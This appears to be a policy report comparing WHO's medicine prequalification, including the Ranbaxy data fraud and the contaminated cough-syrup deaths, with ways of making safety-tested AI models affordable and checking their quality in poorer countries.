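Manufacturers often pay a contract laboratory to run the bioequivalence study. WHO's assessors read the results, but visiting the laboratories was not standard procedure, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO removes three more AIDS drugs from prequalified list*.

In 2004 WHO inspectors began to visit the laboratories that tested the medicines. On 27 May, WHO took two of Cipla's HIV medicines off its prequalification list because of irregularities in a Bombay laboratory's paperwork. The removal did not become widely known until the New York Times reported it, according to aidsmap's *WHO removes Cipla AZT, 3TC products from prequalification list*. In August, WHO removed three products made by another Indian company, Ranbaxy, including a three-drug tablet that was one of the recommended first treatments in poorer countries. Cipla's version of that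 tablet stayed on the list because inspectors found nothing wrong at the laboratory that had tested it, according to aidsmap's *WHO removes three Ranbaxy antiretrovirals from prequalification list*.

WHO also sent a warning letter to all manufacturers. On 9 November it announced that Ranbaxy had withdrawn its seven remaining HIV products, and ten days later that a third Indian company, Hetero, would withdraw six after checking its contract laboratories and finding that they did not follow international rules. Clayden reports both announcements in *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list*. In under six months, 18 HIV products from three companies had left the list, at least temporarily.

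According to aidsmap, WHO reported "serious discrepancies" between the laboratories' original results and the ones it had received, and said that these did not cast doubt on the medicines' purity or stability. But a tablet can contain the right amount of a drug and still release too little of it into the blood, and the discredited trials were the evidence that these medicines released enough.

### How the Ranbaxy fraud came out

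The problem at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker, went far beyond one laboratory. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) reconstructed what happened from more than 1,000 confidential company documents and interviews with current and former employees. In August 2004 the company's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, returned from South Africa with WHO's findings on Vimta, the laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV medicines. Results that should have varied between patients were identical. Many of the patients did not seem to exist, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). Vimta told Eban that it had carried out the studies as required and had not known that Ranbaxy would submit them outside India.

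Kumar asked an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's records with what it had told regulators around the world. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products that Brazil had approved since 2000. Company scientists told Thakur's team that managers had ordered them to use the original brand-name drug in place of Ranbaxy's own in some bioequivalence tests. This compares the original with itself, so the generic appears to match it almost perfectly. Kathy Spreen, a doctor in the company's American office, grew suspicious because the blood concentration curves for two Ranbaxy products exactly matched the originals', although even two batches from the same factory normally differ a little.

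Late in 2004, Kumar told a board committee that some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries was fabricated. He proposed withdrawing the affected medicines and repeating the tests. The directors did not authorize this, and he resigned within two days.

Days after that meeting, Ranbaxy withdrew its seven HIV medicines from WHO's list and promised new trials, which won it praise from some AIDS advocates. In January 2005 its HIV project manager wrote in an email that the company had been "reasonably successful" in keeping WHO from looking closely at its stability data, which show how long a medicine lasts in storage. He wanted no further inspection of the factory at Dewas until the company had fixed its problems there. Other laboratories repeated the bioequivalence trials, and WHO put the medicines back on its list in August 2005. The new trials dealt with the fault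 WHO had found, but according to Thakur, the tablets still had high levels of impurities, broke down easily, and would be useless at best in a hot, humid climate.

Thakur had resigned by then. That August he wrote under a false name to WHO and to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil, and nobody replied. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, whose staff took him seriously. FDA inspectors had found nothing wrong at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory in December 2004. They returned in February 2006, having announced the visit almost three months in advance. This time they knew what to look for, and they found that the factory routinely threw away raw data and kept unlabelled samples in its storage tests.

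On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in the United States to seven criminal counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received more than $48 million under American whistleblower law, and prosecutors charged no executives. The penalty was the largest ever for a generic company, but the FDA had meanwhile let Ranbaxy keep its exclusive right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol medicine, which brought in $600 million of sales in six months. Not all of that was profit, but a $500 million penalty nine years later might not do much to deter a company considering the same fraud.

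A laboratory visit exposed part of Ranbaxy's fraud, and an insider exposed the rest. No one caught it by reading the dossiers, because Ranbaxy had written them to look right. A scheme that relied on AI developers' own test results could miss fraud for the same reason.

### Medicines that nobody had prequalified

WHO at least scrutinized Ranbaxy's HIV medicines. Rethink Priorities estimated that WHO prequalification covers only about 10% of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. Ordinary cough syrup is not covered, and its safety depends on regulators in the countries that make and import it.

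On 21 June 2022, a consignment of children's syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals arrived in The Gambia. On 26 July a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital told the health ministry that unusual numbers of small children were coming in with kidney failure. The ministry advised people to stop using paracetamol syrup on 7 September and promethazine syrup on 16 September. Laboratory tests on 23 medicines then found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic industrial solvents, in four Maiden products. By 29 September the ministry had counted 78 suspected cases, including 66 deaths, according to Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023), in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*. In the records they analysed, all fifteen children who had received dialysis died.

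A later study, *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025), compared 63 sick children with 258 healthy ones from the same villages. About 59% of the sick children had taken one of the suspected syrups, compared with 6% of the healthy ones. The strength of the link is uncertain, because the adjusted odds ratio is only 1.76, while the raw counts give about 22. But the link itself is hard to doubt, because the laboratory found the poison in the syrups and not in other companies' children's medicines.

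Diethylene glycol gets into syrups because some manufacturers use it as a cheap substitute for glycerin or propylene glycol. It killed 107 people in the United States in 1937, and at least 15 major outbreaks have followed, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*. Bastani and colleagues suggest that exporting countries may check exported medicines less strictly than those sold at home, and that poor importing countries may lack the money and staff to test what arrives. Each regulator can then rely on a check that the other has not made.

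Syrups with the same contaminants killed children in Indonesia and Uzbekistan in the same year. By January 2023, at least seven countries had reported confirmed or suspected contamination, with more than 300 deaths in the three worst affected, according to PAHO's *WHO urges action to protect children from contaminated medicines* (2023). Chemistry World's *Deadly glycol contamination discovered in Uzbekistan* reports that the syrups sent to Uzbekistan came from another Indian company, Marion Biotech. The contamination was not limited to imports, since Indonesian companies had made some of the products, according to DW's *WHO calls for 'immediate' action after cough syrup deaths* (2023).

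In autumn 2025, at least 20 children died in India after taking Indian-made cough syrups contaminated with the solvent diethylene glycol (DEG). *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025) names one of the syrups as Coldrif, made by Sresan. India has a large drug industry and a national regulator, but DEG still got into its children's medicines after three years of warnings.

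Expensive hospital medicines can fail too. *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* reports that 14% to 24% of cancer medicines surveyed at health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa were substandard or falsified. Unlike a poisoned syrup, a weak cancer medicine may go unnoticed because doctors expect some patients to die despite treatment.

### How many medicines are bad?

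In 2017, WHO estimated that about one in ten medicines in poorer countries is substandard or falsified. The estimate comes from 100 published papers that reported tests on 48,218 samples from 88 countries. The failure rate was 10.5% in low-income countries (1,166 of 11,156 samples) and 10.6% in middle-income countries (3,906 of 36,884), according to Center for Biosimilars' *WHO 1 in 10 drugs is falsified or substandard*.

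With so many samples, the margin of error is well under one percentage point, but the estimate is less certain than that suggests, because the margin allows for chance and not for an unrepresentative choice of medicines. Most of the studies tested malaria or tuberculosis medicines from shops in sub-Saharan Africa, and none took account of how much of each brand people buy, as *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines* points out.

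Weighting brands by market share can greatly change a survey's estimated failure rate. Suppose one brand has 90% of sales and a failure rate of 2%, while nine small brands share the other 10% and have a failure rate of 12%. A survey that buys the same number of packs of each brand will find a failure rate of 11%, but only 3% of the packs patients take home are bad. If the popular brand were the bad one, the survey would underestimate the share of bad packs.

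Newer reviews have mostly found higher rates. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* cites one review that put the share of bad medicines at 12.4% in all low- and middle-income countries and 18.9% in Africa, and another that put it at 25%. Reviews of single types of medicine found that 17.4% of antibiotics, 15.4% of heart medicines and 10.8% of diabetes medicines were bad. These reviews draw on similar kinds of studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. They also do not show that quality got worse after 2017.

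The surveys measure more than how well regulators oversee the medicines they have approved. They also count falsified products, which never had a genuine approval, and some substandard tablets that left the factory in good condition but spoiled in a hot storeroom. A regulator would need to know the cause of a failure, because police work is a remedy for falsification, cooler warehouses for spoilage, and factory inspections for poor manufacturing.

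The estimates of harm rest on the same figures. WHO estimates that poorer countries spend $30.5 billion a year on bad medicines, which is close to a tenth of a $300 billion market. *The role of constraints and information gaps* reports estimates that bad medicines also cause more than 200,000 child deaths a year from malaria and pneumonia. Even if the true prevalence were half WHO's estimate, the problem would be enormous, so the uncertainty matters more for deciding which medicines to test first than for deciding whether to act.

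### The cost of slow reviews

Slow approval can keep good medicines from patients. Cipla's two-drug HIV tablet left WHO's list on 27 May 2004 and returned on 30 November, after new trials and inspections confirmed its bioequivalence. For those six months, buyers who followed the list lost a supplier of a product that turned out to meet the standard. Clayden approved of WHO's vigilance but complained about how long reinstatement took.

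Prequalification takes longer for new products. *Despite Reforms, WHO 'Prequalification' Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent* (Santos and Fletcher, 2022) reports that WHO was short of permanent staff and relied heavily on consultants, who reviewed dossiers inconsistently. Both problems got worse when applications rose during the pandemic. WHO's director of prequalification objected that the study behind these findings had looked at only 26 of 1,125 products (Ravelo, 2022, *WHO product review process needs better clarity*). The sample was small, but its timings were close to WHO's own.

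National registration adds to the wait. If a product takes 17 months to get through WHO and another two years to get through a national regulator, it reaches patients after 41 months. With a six-month abridged review and a national decision within 90 days, it would reach them after nine. If the medicine would save 1,000 lives a year, nearly 2,700 people would die because of the extra 32 months. This is a worst case, since a manufacturer may be able to apply to both at once and patients may have an older treatment in the meantime. But regulators have more reason to be careful than quick, because officials who approve a bad medicine can expect a scandal, while hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good one.

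### When donors leave

Governments don't have to follow donors' quality rules when they spend their own money, and many face strong pressure to take the lowest bid.

The lowest bid can look sensible even when it is a bad bargain. Suppose a government has $3 million to spend on either a prequalified medicine at $3.00 a pack, with 1% of packs bad, or an unchecked one at $2.70, with 10.5% bad. The unchecked medicine would provide slightly more good packs, about 994,000 compared with 990,000, but patients would also receive about 117,000 bad packs instead of 10,000. A health ministry that compares bids on price alone will not see the difference in quality, because finding it would require laboratory tests.

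These numbers are invented, and the danger from donor withdrawal is still more a forecast than a measured effect. A government could avoid this danger by writing prequalification into its own purchasing rules. South Africa relied on WHO in a similar way in 2004, when WHO inspected Vimta on its behalf. This reduced competition, because Ranbaxy's South African partner withdrew from the national tender for HIV medicines, leaving two generic bidders.

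Prequalification also depends on very few funders. The largest, Unitaid, paid for about half of it in 2022. To replace Unitaid's share of a $35 million budget, fee income would have had to rise from $10.5 million to $28 million. Unitaid's money was restricted to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which helps explain why WHO checks medicines for those diseases so thoroughly but checks so few others.

In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave WHO, and it closed its aid agency, USAID, later that year. The direct loss to prequalification was probably modest, since USAID had been a minor funder. The indirect losses could be larger, because manufacturers have less reason to seek a listing if donors place smaller orders, and WHO will find it harder to hire assessors with less money. National regulators took longer to register prequalified products in 2025, but no evidence links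 this to the cuts.

### Do strict standards protect patients or deny them treatment?

In 2004 the American AIDS programme, PEPFAR, would pay only for medicines that the FDA had approved. The activist Gregg Gonsalves argued that the United States was using the faulty trials to undermine trust in WHO's whole system and push countries towards brand-name drugs. Others suspected WHO, and India Environment Portal's *Victimised?* (2004) asked whether it was targeting Indian manufacturers. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the 90-odd medicines WHO had assessed were generics, according to MSF Access Campaign's *Two Cipla AIDS Drugs Removed from WHO Prequalification List*, and delisted products could return after new trials.

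Ranbaxy's conduct was a good argument for a strict standard. A company official told Thakur that the company took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest and it was least likely to be caught. A lower standard for poor countries would have encouraged more of this. The prospect of American sales also led several Indian companies to improve their operations, according to The New York Review of Books.

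But the leader among those companies was Ranbaxy. The FDA approved Ranbaxy's HIV medicines for PEPFAR, and announced the approval of one for children ten days after a conference call with Thakur about fabricated data. WHO's inspectors had found the false trials a year earlier. So the case supports checking medicines for poor countries as strictly as those for rich ones, but it gives no reason to think that only a rich country's regulator can check them.

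WHO's advice in 2004 was more flexible than either side's position. WHO told patients on delisted medicines to switch to another prequalified product, but to keep taking the delisted one if they couldn't get a replacement, because going without treatment was riskier than taking a medicine of unproven bioequivalence. It advised against switching to products that had never been prequalified.

A calculation shows why this was reasonable for HIV but would be terrible advice for cough syrup. Suppose that for every 100 patients, a sound HIV medicine prevents 25 deaths and a defective one causes 5 extra deaths. Taking an unverified medicine is better than going without as long as the chance that it is defective is below 25/30, or about 83%. A cough syrup mostly provides comfort. If a sound one does as much good as preventing one death per 100,000 children, and a poisoned one kills half of those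 who take it, even a 1-in-50,000 chance of poison is too high. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds would be far apart with any plausible ones.

The calculation only covers a patient who needs treatment today. If buyers always accept unverified medicines in an emergency, manufacturers have less reason to pay for honest trials, and the next patient faces the same choice. Temporary approval deals with this better than a ban. For example, the Expert Review Panel that advises the Global Fund can clear a medicine for a limited time while its manufacturer completes the full assessment.

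### Which failures were repaired?

WHO fixed the gap in its trial checks fastest. By August 2004 it was routinely inspecting contract laboratories, only three months after the European Union began requiring such inspections. It still inspects them, but it agrees the dates in advance, which could give a laboratory time to forge records. Ranbaxy's staff allegedly aged a forged document overnight in a steam room.

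A 2012 settlement in an American court barred Ranbaxy from selling medicines from several of its Indian factories in the United States until it could prove their quality, and required independent audits. The settlement gave no such protection to patients in Africa and Latin America, where the fabrication had been worst.

Warnings about contaminated syrups now come sooner. In 2022, 71 days passed between the Gambian doctor's report and WHO's worldwide alert. In 2025, WHO issued its alert 13 days after it first noticed clusters of sick children in India. Faster alerts limit deaths but don't prevent the solvent from getting into the syrup.

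India has responded mainly by restricting sales. In June 2026 its government moved to limit cough syrups to patients with a prescription, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cough Syrups To Be Available Only With Doctor's Prescription* (2026). It also ended an exemption for looser sales in villages of fewer than 1,000 people, according to Outlook India's *Govt Ends Special Exemption For Cough Syrups. What It Means*. These rules mean fewer children will take syrups they don't need, but a doctor can't tell a contaminated bottle from a safe one. Testing every batch of solvent before it goes into a syrup would address the contamination itself.

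Regulators still tend to act after patients have died. The same month, Indian regulators cancelled Jackson Laboratories' licences for manufacturing violations, after a series of maternal deaths in Rajasthan raised concerns about oxytocin injections, according to Outlook India's *Could One Drug Trigger a National Health Scare?* (2026). *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) traced a pattern of legal loopholes and delayed accountability at three drug companies.

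WHO has done less about the narrow range of medicines it covers. It has added some, such as insulin, but even before the United States left WHO, Rethink Priorities understood that a hiring freeze might be blocking further expansion.

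## Can pricing or licensing make safety-tested AI models affordable?

AI companies already charge less in some poorer countries, but mainly for subscriptions, which a clinic can't build into its own software. Tiered prices rarely affected the quality of medicines because patients got the same tablets, but a cheap AI subscription often comes with a smaller model. Compulsory licences, which cut the price of several HIV medicines, would do much less for AI because permission to copy a model is of little use to a government that doesn't have its weights.

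### Subscriptions in India

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a more basic plan than Plus, in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month. Plus cost 1,999 rupees, according to TelecomTalk. In January 2026 OpenAI extended Go to every country where it offers ChatGPT. Go costs $8 a month in the United States, where Plus costs $20, and has local prices in some other markets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). At 90 rupees to the dollar, Indians pay about 45% less than Americans for Go but slightly more for Plus.

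Many Indians have so far paid nothing for AI subscriptions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go from 4 November 2025. Google gave 18 months of its AI Pro plan to customers on certain 5G plans from the phone company Jio, and the AI search company Perplexity gave a year of its Pro plan to about 360 million customers of the phone company Airtel. BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India* (2025) describes these offers as competition for users rather than generosity.

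The first free years of ChatGPT Go have ended, and subscriptions renew at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Some people who try to cancel are offered a price of 99 rupees a month for three months. The offer may appear after they complain about the price and name Google's Gemini as their alternative, according to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (2026). Abbott also cut the price of its HIV medicine once buyers had an alternative. Advertisers now pay part of the cost of ChatGPT, since OpenAI began showing adverts to adults on the Free and Go plans in India in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026).

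Students can get access through their universities. OpenAI has announced more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences through Indian institutions, including the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi.

### Which model do people on cheap plans get?

Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, even when they ask ChatGPT to think harder. Plus users get GPT-6 Sol, and the most expensive plans add GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. But a cheap plan can include a company's most capable model. Google launched its AI Plus plan in India in December 2025, also at 399 rupees a month, with more access to Gemini 3 Pro, then its most capable model, according to *Do more with AI for less* (Kansal, 2025).

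Luna is a safety-tested model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results for the versions of Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August 2026.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers about non-violent crime | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Safe answers about self-harm | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Safe replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm | 90.1% | 91.1% |
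| HealthBench (general health questions) | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Luna's safeguards are about as good as Sol's, but Luna is clearly worse at answering clinicians' questions. Both models made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the older GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On two other sets of questions, Sol again made about 60% fewer errors, but Luna made only about 30% fewer. Using the cheap plan therefore makes little difference to a patient with a general question, but more to a clinical officer with a hard case.

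OpenAI ran these tests itself, with the models at their lowest reasoning setting. It left out the system-level safeguards that users get, so the product may be safer than the scores suggest. Subscribers to the Plus plan have since moved to GPT-6, which may have widened the gap between the plans. Luna also did well in an outside study by Azime and colleagues, scoring 96.7 for safety in African languages. Offering a smaller model from a developer that tests carefully can be a reasonable form of tiering, as long as the buyer knows which model it is.

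### What clinics and governments pay

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* explains that the Go plan excludes use through the API, which OpenAI bills separately. A clinic would need the API to connect its own software to the model. At list price, a start-up in Nairobi pays as much per token as one in San Francisco. It may also get a different version from ChatGPT users, because OpenAI left July's versions of Sol and Luna in some of its other products when it updated ChatGPT in August.

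Choosing a smaller model can save developers more than most discounts would. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in the family, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. The company's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, covers all three models and explains that OpenAI adapted the safeguards to what each one can do.

Governments also make their own agreements. *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026) covers the first year of a partnership between Rwanda, Anthropic and the training company ALX to bring AI into teaching. *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* (Nyambura) reports that Kenya and Anthropic have signed a joint declaration on skills, research, safety and public-sector uses. Such partnerships could lead to cheap access for clinics, but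 training teachers and civil servants does not itself lower the price of a consultation. A health ministry would need a contract that specifies the model version, the price per token and how long both will last.

### Why tiering is easy for subscriptions and harder for tokens

A drug company that charges less in some countries has to stop the cheaper packs from crossing borders. An AI company keeps its product on its own servers and can tie each account to a country by phone number or payment method. Phone companies make this easier because they give AI companies access to millions of customers with verified identities, as Business Today's *From free for a year to card on file* (2026) notes.

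Resale is a bigger problem when customers pay per token. Someone with a discounted account in Kenya could sell access to customers in California over the internet, without shipping or customs. Zhang and colleagues found that anonymous resellers of AI models already exist. A limit on use would remove most of the profit. For example, Anthropic could give clinics 75% off Claude Fable 5.2 and limit each one to 100 consultations a day, worth $4.40 in total at full price. A clinic that resold its whole allowance would make at most $3.30 a day and have no consultations left for its patients.

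The discount would cost Anthropic about $600,000 a year in revenue if 1,000 clinics, each with 50 consultations a day, would otherwise have paid full price. Few would have paid that much, so the loss would be smaller.

The cost of running a model sets a lower limit on its price. Once a company has developed a medicine, making another tablet often costs very little, but every answer from a model uses chips and electricity. If the million output tokens that Anthropic sells for $40 cost a hypothetical $10 to generate, selling them at cost would be a 75% discount, but they would still cost about 17 times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's did at launch.

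The same arithmetic helps explain why cheap plans come with small models. At list prices, a person who asks ten questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens in and 400 out, would use about $7.20 of Fable 5.2 a month, but only 77 cents of the small GPT-5.4 mini. A 399-rupee subscription, worth about $4.40, would cover GPT-5.4 mini but not Fable 5.2. Companies' own costs are lower than their list prices, but the gap between large and small models remains.

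Scarce computing power can make a discount much more expensive for the provider. If every chip is busy, serving a clinic at $10 means turning away a customer who would pay $40. Selling spare capacity at quiet times would avoid this. During California's winter, nine to five in Nairobi is 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California. An American provider with mostly American customers could therefore offer East African clinics a low daytime price at little cost, although European customers start work at about the same time as Kenyan ones.

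Falling prices may also help buyers more than tiering does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The price halved about every three months, so waiting roughly six months would have saved as much as a 75% discount. Prices may not keep falling at that rate, and the best model can stay expensive. But a clinic's questions about fever and drug doses don't get harder each year, so it can benefit from falling prices in a way that a company that always needs the best model cannot.

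### The WHO, ITU and WIPO framework

WHO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), all UN agencies, published guidance on intellectual property for health AI in July 2026. The guidance is non-binding, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*.

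WIPO's chapter on access, *Commercialization pathways*, recommends differential (tiered) pricing and field-of-use licences, which limit the buyer to a certain disease, region or type of market. For example, a company could sell a tool for reading X-rays itself in Europe and license a Kenyan firm to offer the same tool for tuberculosis screening in East Africa.

The agencies also favour running the model on the developer's servers. Poorer health services could pay less for the same service, and the developer could update it and monitor its quality everywhere. Hosting would also keep the system-level safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. The agencies acknowledge drawbacks, including unreliable internet connections, patients' data leaving the country and the risk that the service ends. They suggest local data storage, tools that work offline and clear commitments to keep the service running.

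Qure.ai, an Indian company, makes software that looks for tuberculosis and other diseases in chest X-rays. The company works in more than 90 countries and serves about 15 million patients a year. By late 2024 it had 18 clearances from the FDA, and an independent evaluation found that its tuberculosis software met WHO's performance standards. Health ministries could therefore buy a product designed for clinics like theirs and rely on these outside checks.

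A general language model is harder to license for a single field. A licence for tuberculosis screening more or less matches what X-ray-reading software can do, but a downloaded language model will answer questions on any subject, whatever its licence permits. A field limit works better on a hosted service, where the provider can filter out other uses. The agencies' advice on managing intellectual property focuses largely on predictive AI, such as image readers, and they note that generative AI may need further consideration.

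The larger weakness is that the company decides whether to offer a discount and to whom. Patients in Colombia had the same problem when ViiV left them out of its voluntary licence for dolutegravir.

### Could a government license a model without consent?

A compulsory licence on a medicine's patent is often enough to get a generic made, because the patent has to disclose the invention and a competent chemist can make the same molecule.

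Patents rarely stop anyone from copying a language model. They can cover methods of building and training AI, but the rules vary by country, according to WIPO's *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP* (2026). India, for instance, requires a technical advance beyond computer programming. A patent on a training method doesn't include the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Companies protect the weights as trade secrets, which they never have to publish and which stay protected as long as they stay secret. A government that licensed every patent on Claude would have permission to build a similar model, but would still need the data, chips and engineers.

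A government could instead try to order the company to hand over the weights. The case for such powers comes mainly from medicines. KEI, which campaigns for access to medicines, told the World Health Assembly that governments' duty to regulate industry can include requiring companies to share intellectual property, data and manufacturing know-how. Trade secret law doesn't obviously rule this out. WIPO describes it as protection against people who obtain or use a secret dishonestly, and obtaining the weights through a court order under a published law isn't dishonest.

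The practical case against it is stronger. Kenya has no power over servers in Virginia, and the company could respond by leaving the country. When Abbott withdrew its applications for new medicines from Thailand, Thai patients could keep taking the ones they already had, but an AI company could switch off its service the same day.

Running the copy would also be difficult. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 had GPUs. A poorer government could rent GPUs abroad, but it would then depend on a foreign provider again and pay for every answer.

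The copy would also lack the developer's system-level safeguards. A government that obtained only the weights behind Claude Fable 5.2 might get something closer to Mythos 5.2, the version Anthropic reserves for vetted specialists, than to the product it wanted for its clinics. If the weights leaked, criminals could use them too.

A compulsory licence makes more sense for a narrow patented tool, such as software that guides a nurse through an ultrasound scan. The patent would describe the method, and a local firm could train its own small model to use it. A health regulator would still have to test the firm's model, as it would a generic drug from a new factory.

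Brazil got lower medicine prices partly by threatening to issue a compulsory licence, but the threat worked because generic companies could supply the medicine. A health ministry bargaining with OpenAI has a similar alternative in open-weight models, which it can use without a compulsory licence.

### Open weights as a licence without quality conditions

A developer that releases open weights in effect grants a voluntary licence to the whole world, so nobody has to negotiate for a country such as Colombia to be covered. But the Medicines Patent Pool requires the companies it licenses to meet quality standards, and open-weight licences generally have no such requirement.

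OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a common software licence that lets anyone change and sell them. People who pass on modified files must mark them as changed. A company that runs a model and answers questions over the internet doesn't pass on any files, so it can compress the model without telling its customers. The licence doesn't require anyone to test the compressed model.

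Licence conditions alone would not solve the problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence banned it. The paper also found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. After release, a developer cannot remove bad copies of a model from thousands of laptops, whereas the Medicines Patent Pool can end a careless manufacturer's right to sell medicines.

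Buyers who want open weights can choose American models as well as Chinese ones. Google offers Gemma, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Munga argues that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and could switch if American companies offered competitive products. A wider choice makes it easier for buyers to reject a model that does badly on safety tests, though American models aren't automatically safer.

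### Distillation, the nearest thing to a generic

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains a cheaper model to give similar ones. As with a generic medicine, this avoids much of the original developer's research cost.

A generic drug contains the same molecule as the original, however, so evidence of the original's safety applies to it too. A distilled model has different weights from the strong model and learns only from the answers in its training data. If the developer collected answers about mathematics and code, the new model may learn the strong model's skills without learning when to refuse. It needs its own safety tests because the strong model's results are weak evidence of its safety.

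Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Gomes lists possible remedies for unauthorised copying, including hidden marks in a model's outputs, registries of where models came from, and legal liability.

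AI companies could also license distillation for public benefit. OpenAI or Anthropic might let a Ugandan health service train a small Luganda model on its frontier model's answers, provided the training data included refusals and somebody tested the small model before patients used it. This would resemble the Medicines Patent Pool more closely than an ordinary open-weight release does. The company would give up some control over its model's answers but wouldn't have to reveal the model's weights.

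### Could the cheap supply stop?

The United States is trying to limit Chinese developers' use of chips and distillation. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

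Clinics that have already downloaded a Chinese model would keep it, because the developer can't recall the weights. Hosts in other countries could go on selling access. The main loss would be new versions, which would affect safety as well as ability, since newer open-weight models had lower violation rates in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital simulation. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights altogether, buyers would have to choose between ageing models and whatever American or European developers released.

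Closed services can stop more suddenly. A company can end a free offer, raise its prices or leave a country. American restrictions already keep some services out of Cuba and Belarus. A clinic could protect itself by keeping its patient records and instructions in a form that works with several models and testing a second model before it needs one.

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative would push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, while subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more people where their use can be checked. Part of his evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. Large companies differ from clinics, but a nurse who loses access to a cheap model probably won't wait for her ministry to approve another. If the United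 States wants to cut off the supply of cheap models, it would be safer to have subsidised access in place first.

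## How would prequalification of low-cost AI models work?

In 2026, WHO opened a pilot to prequalify AI software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, according to its *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. A language model that answers a nurse's questions would be harder to assess than software with a single job, but many of the same steps would apply.

### WHO's pilot for tuberculosis software

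The software gives each X-ray a score, and the clinic sends people who score above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test. WHO accepts a product only if it replaces the person who reads the X-ray, and only if WHO's tuberculosis department has already endorsed it.

That endorsement depends on an independent test. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND, a Geneva diagnostics foundation, ran the first assessment. FIND's test set consists mostly of X-rays from low- and middle-income countries, with laboratory results and expert readings for comparison, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026). EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products met WHO's standard for people aged 15 and over.

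Prequalification adds checks on the company. WHO reviews a dossier, inspects the manufacturing site and checks the labels and instructions. WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* lists a 2026 fee of $18,700 for a full assessment, or $8,800 if a WHO-recognised regulator has already approved the product. There is also a fee of $4,400 a year.

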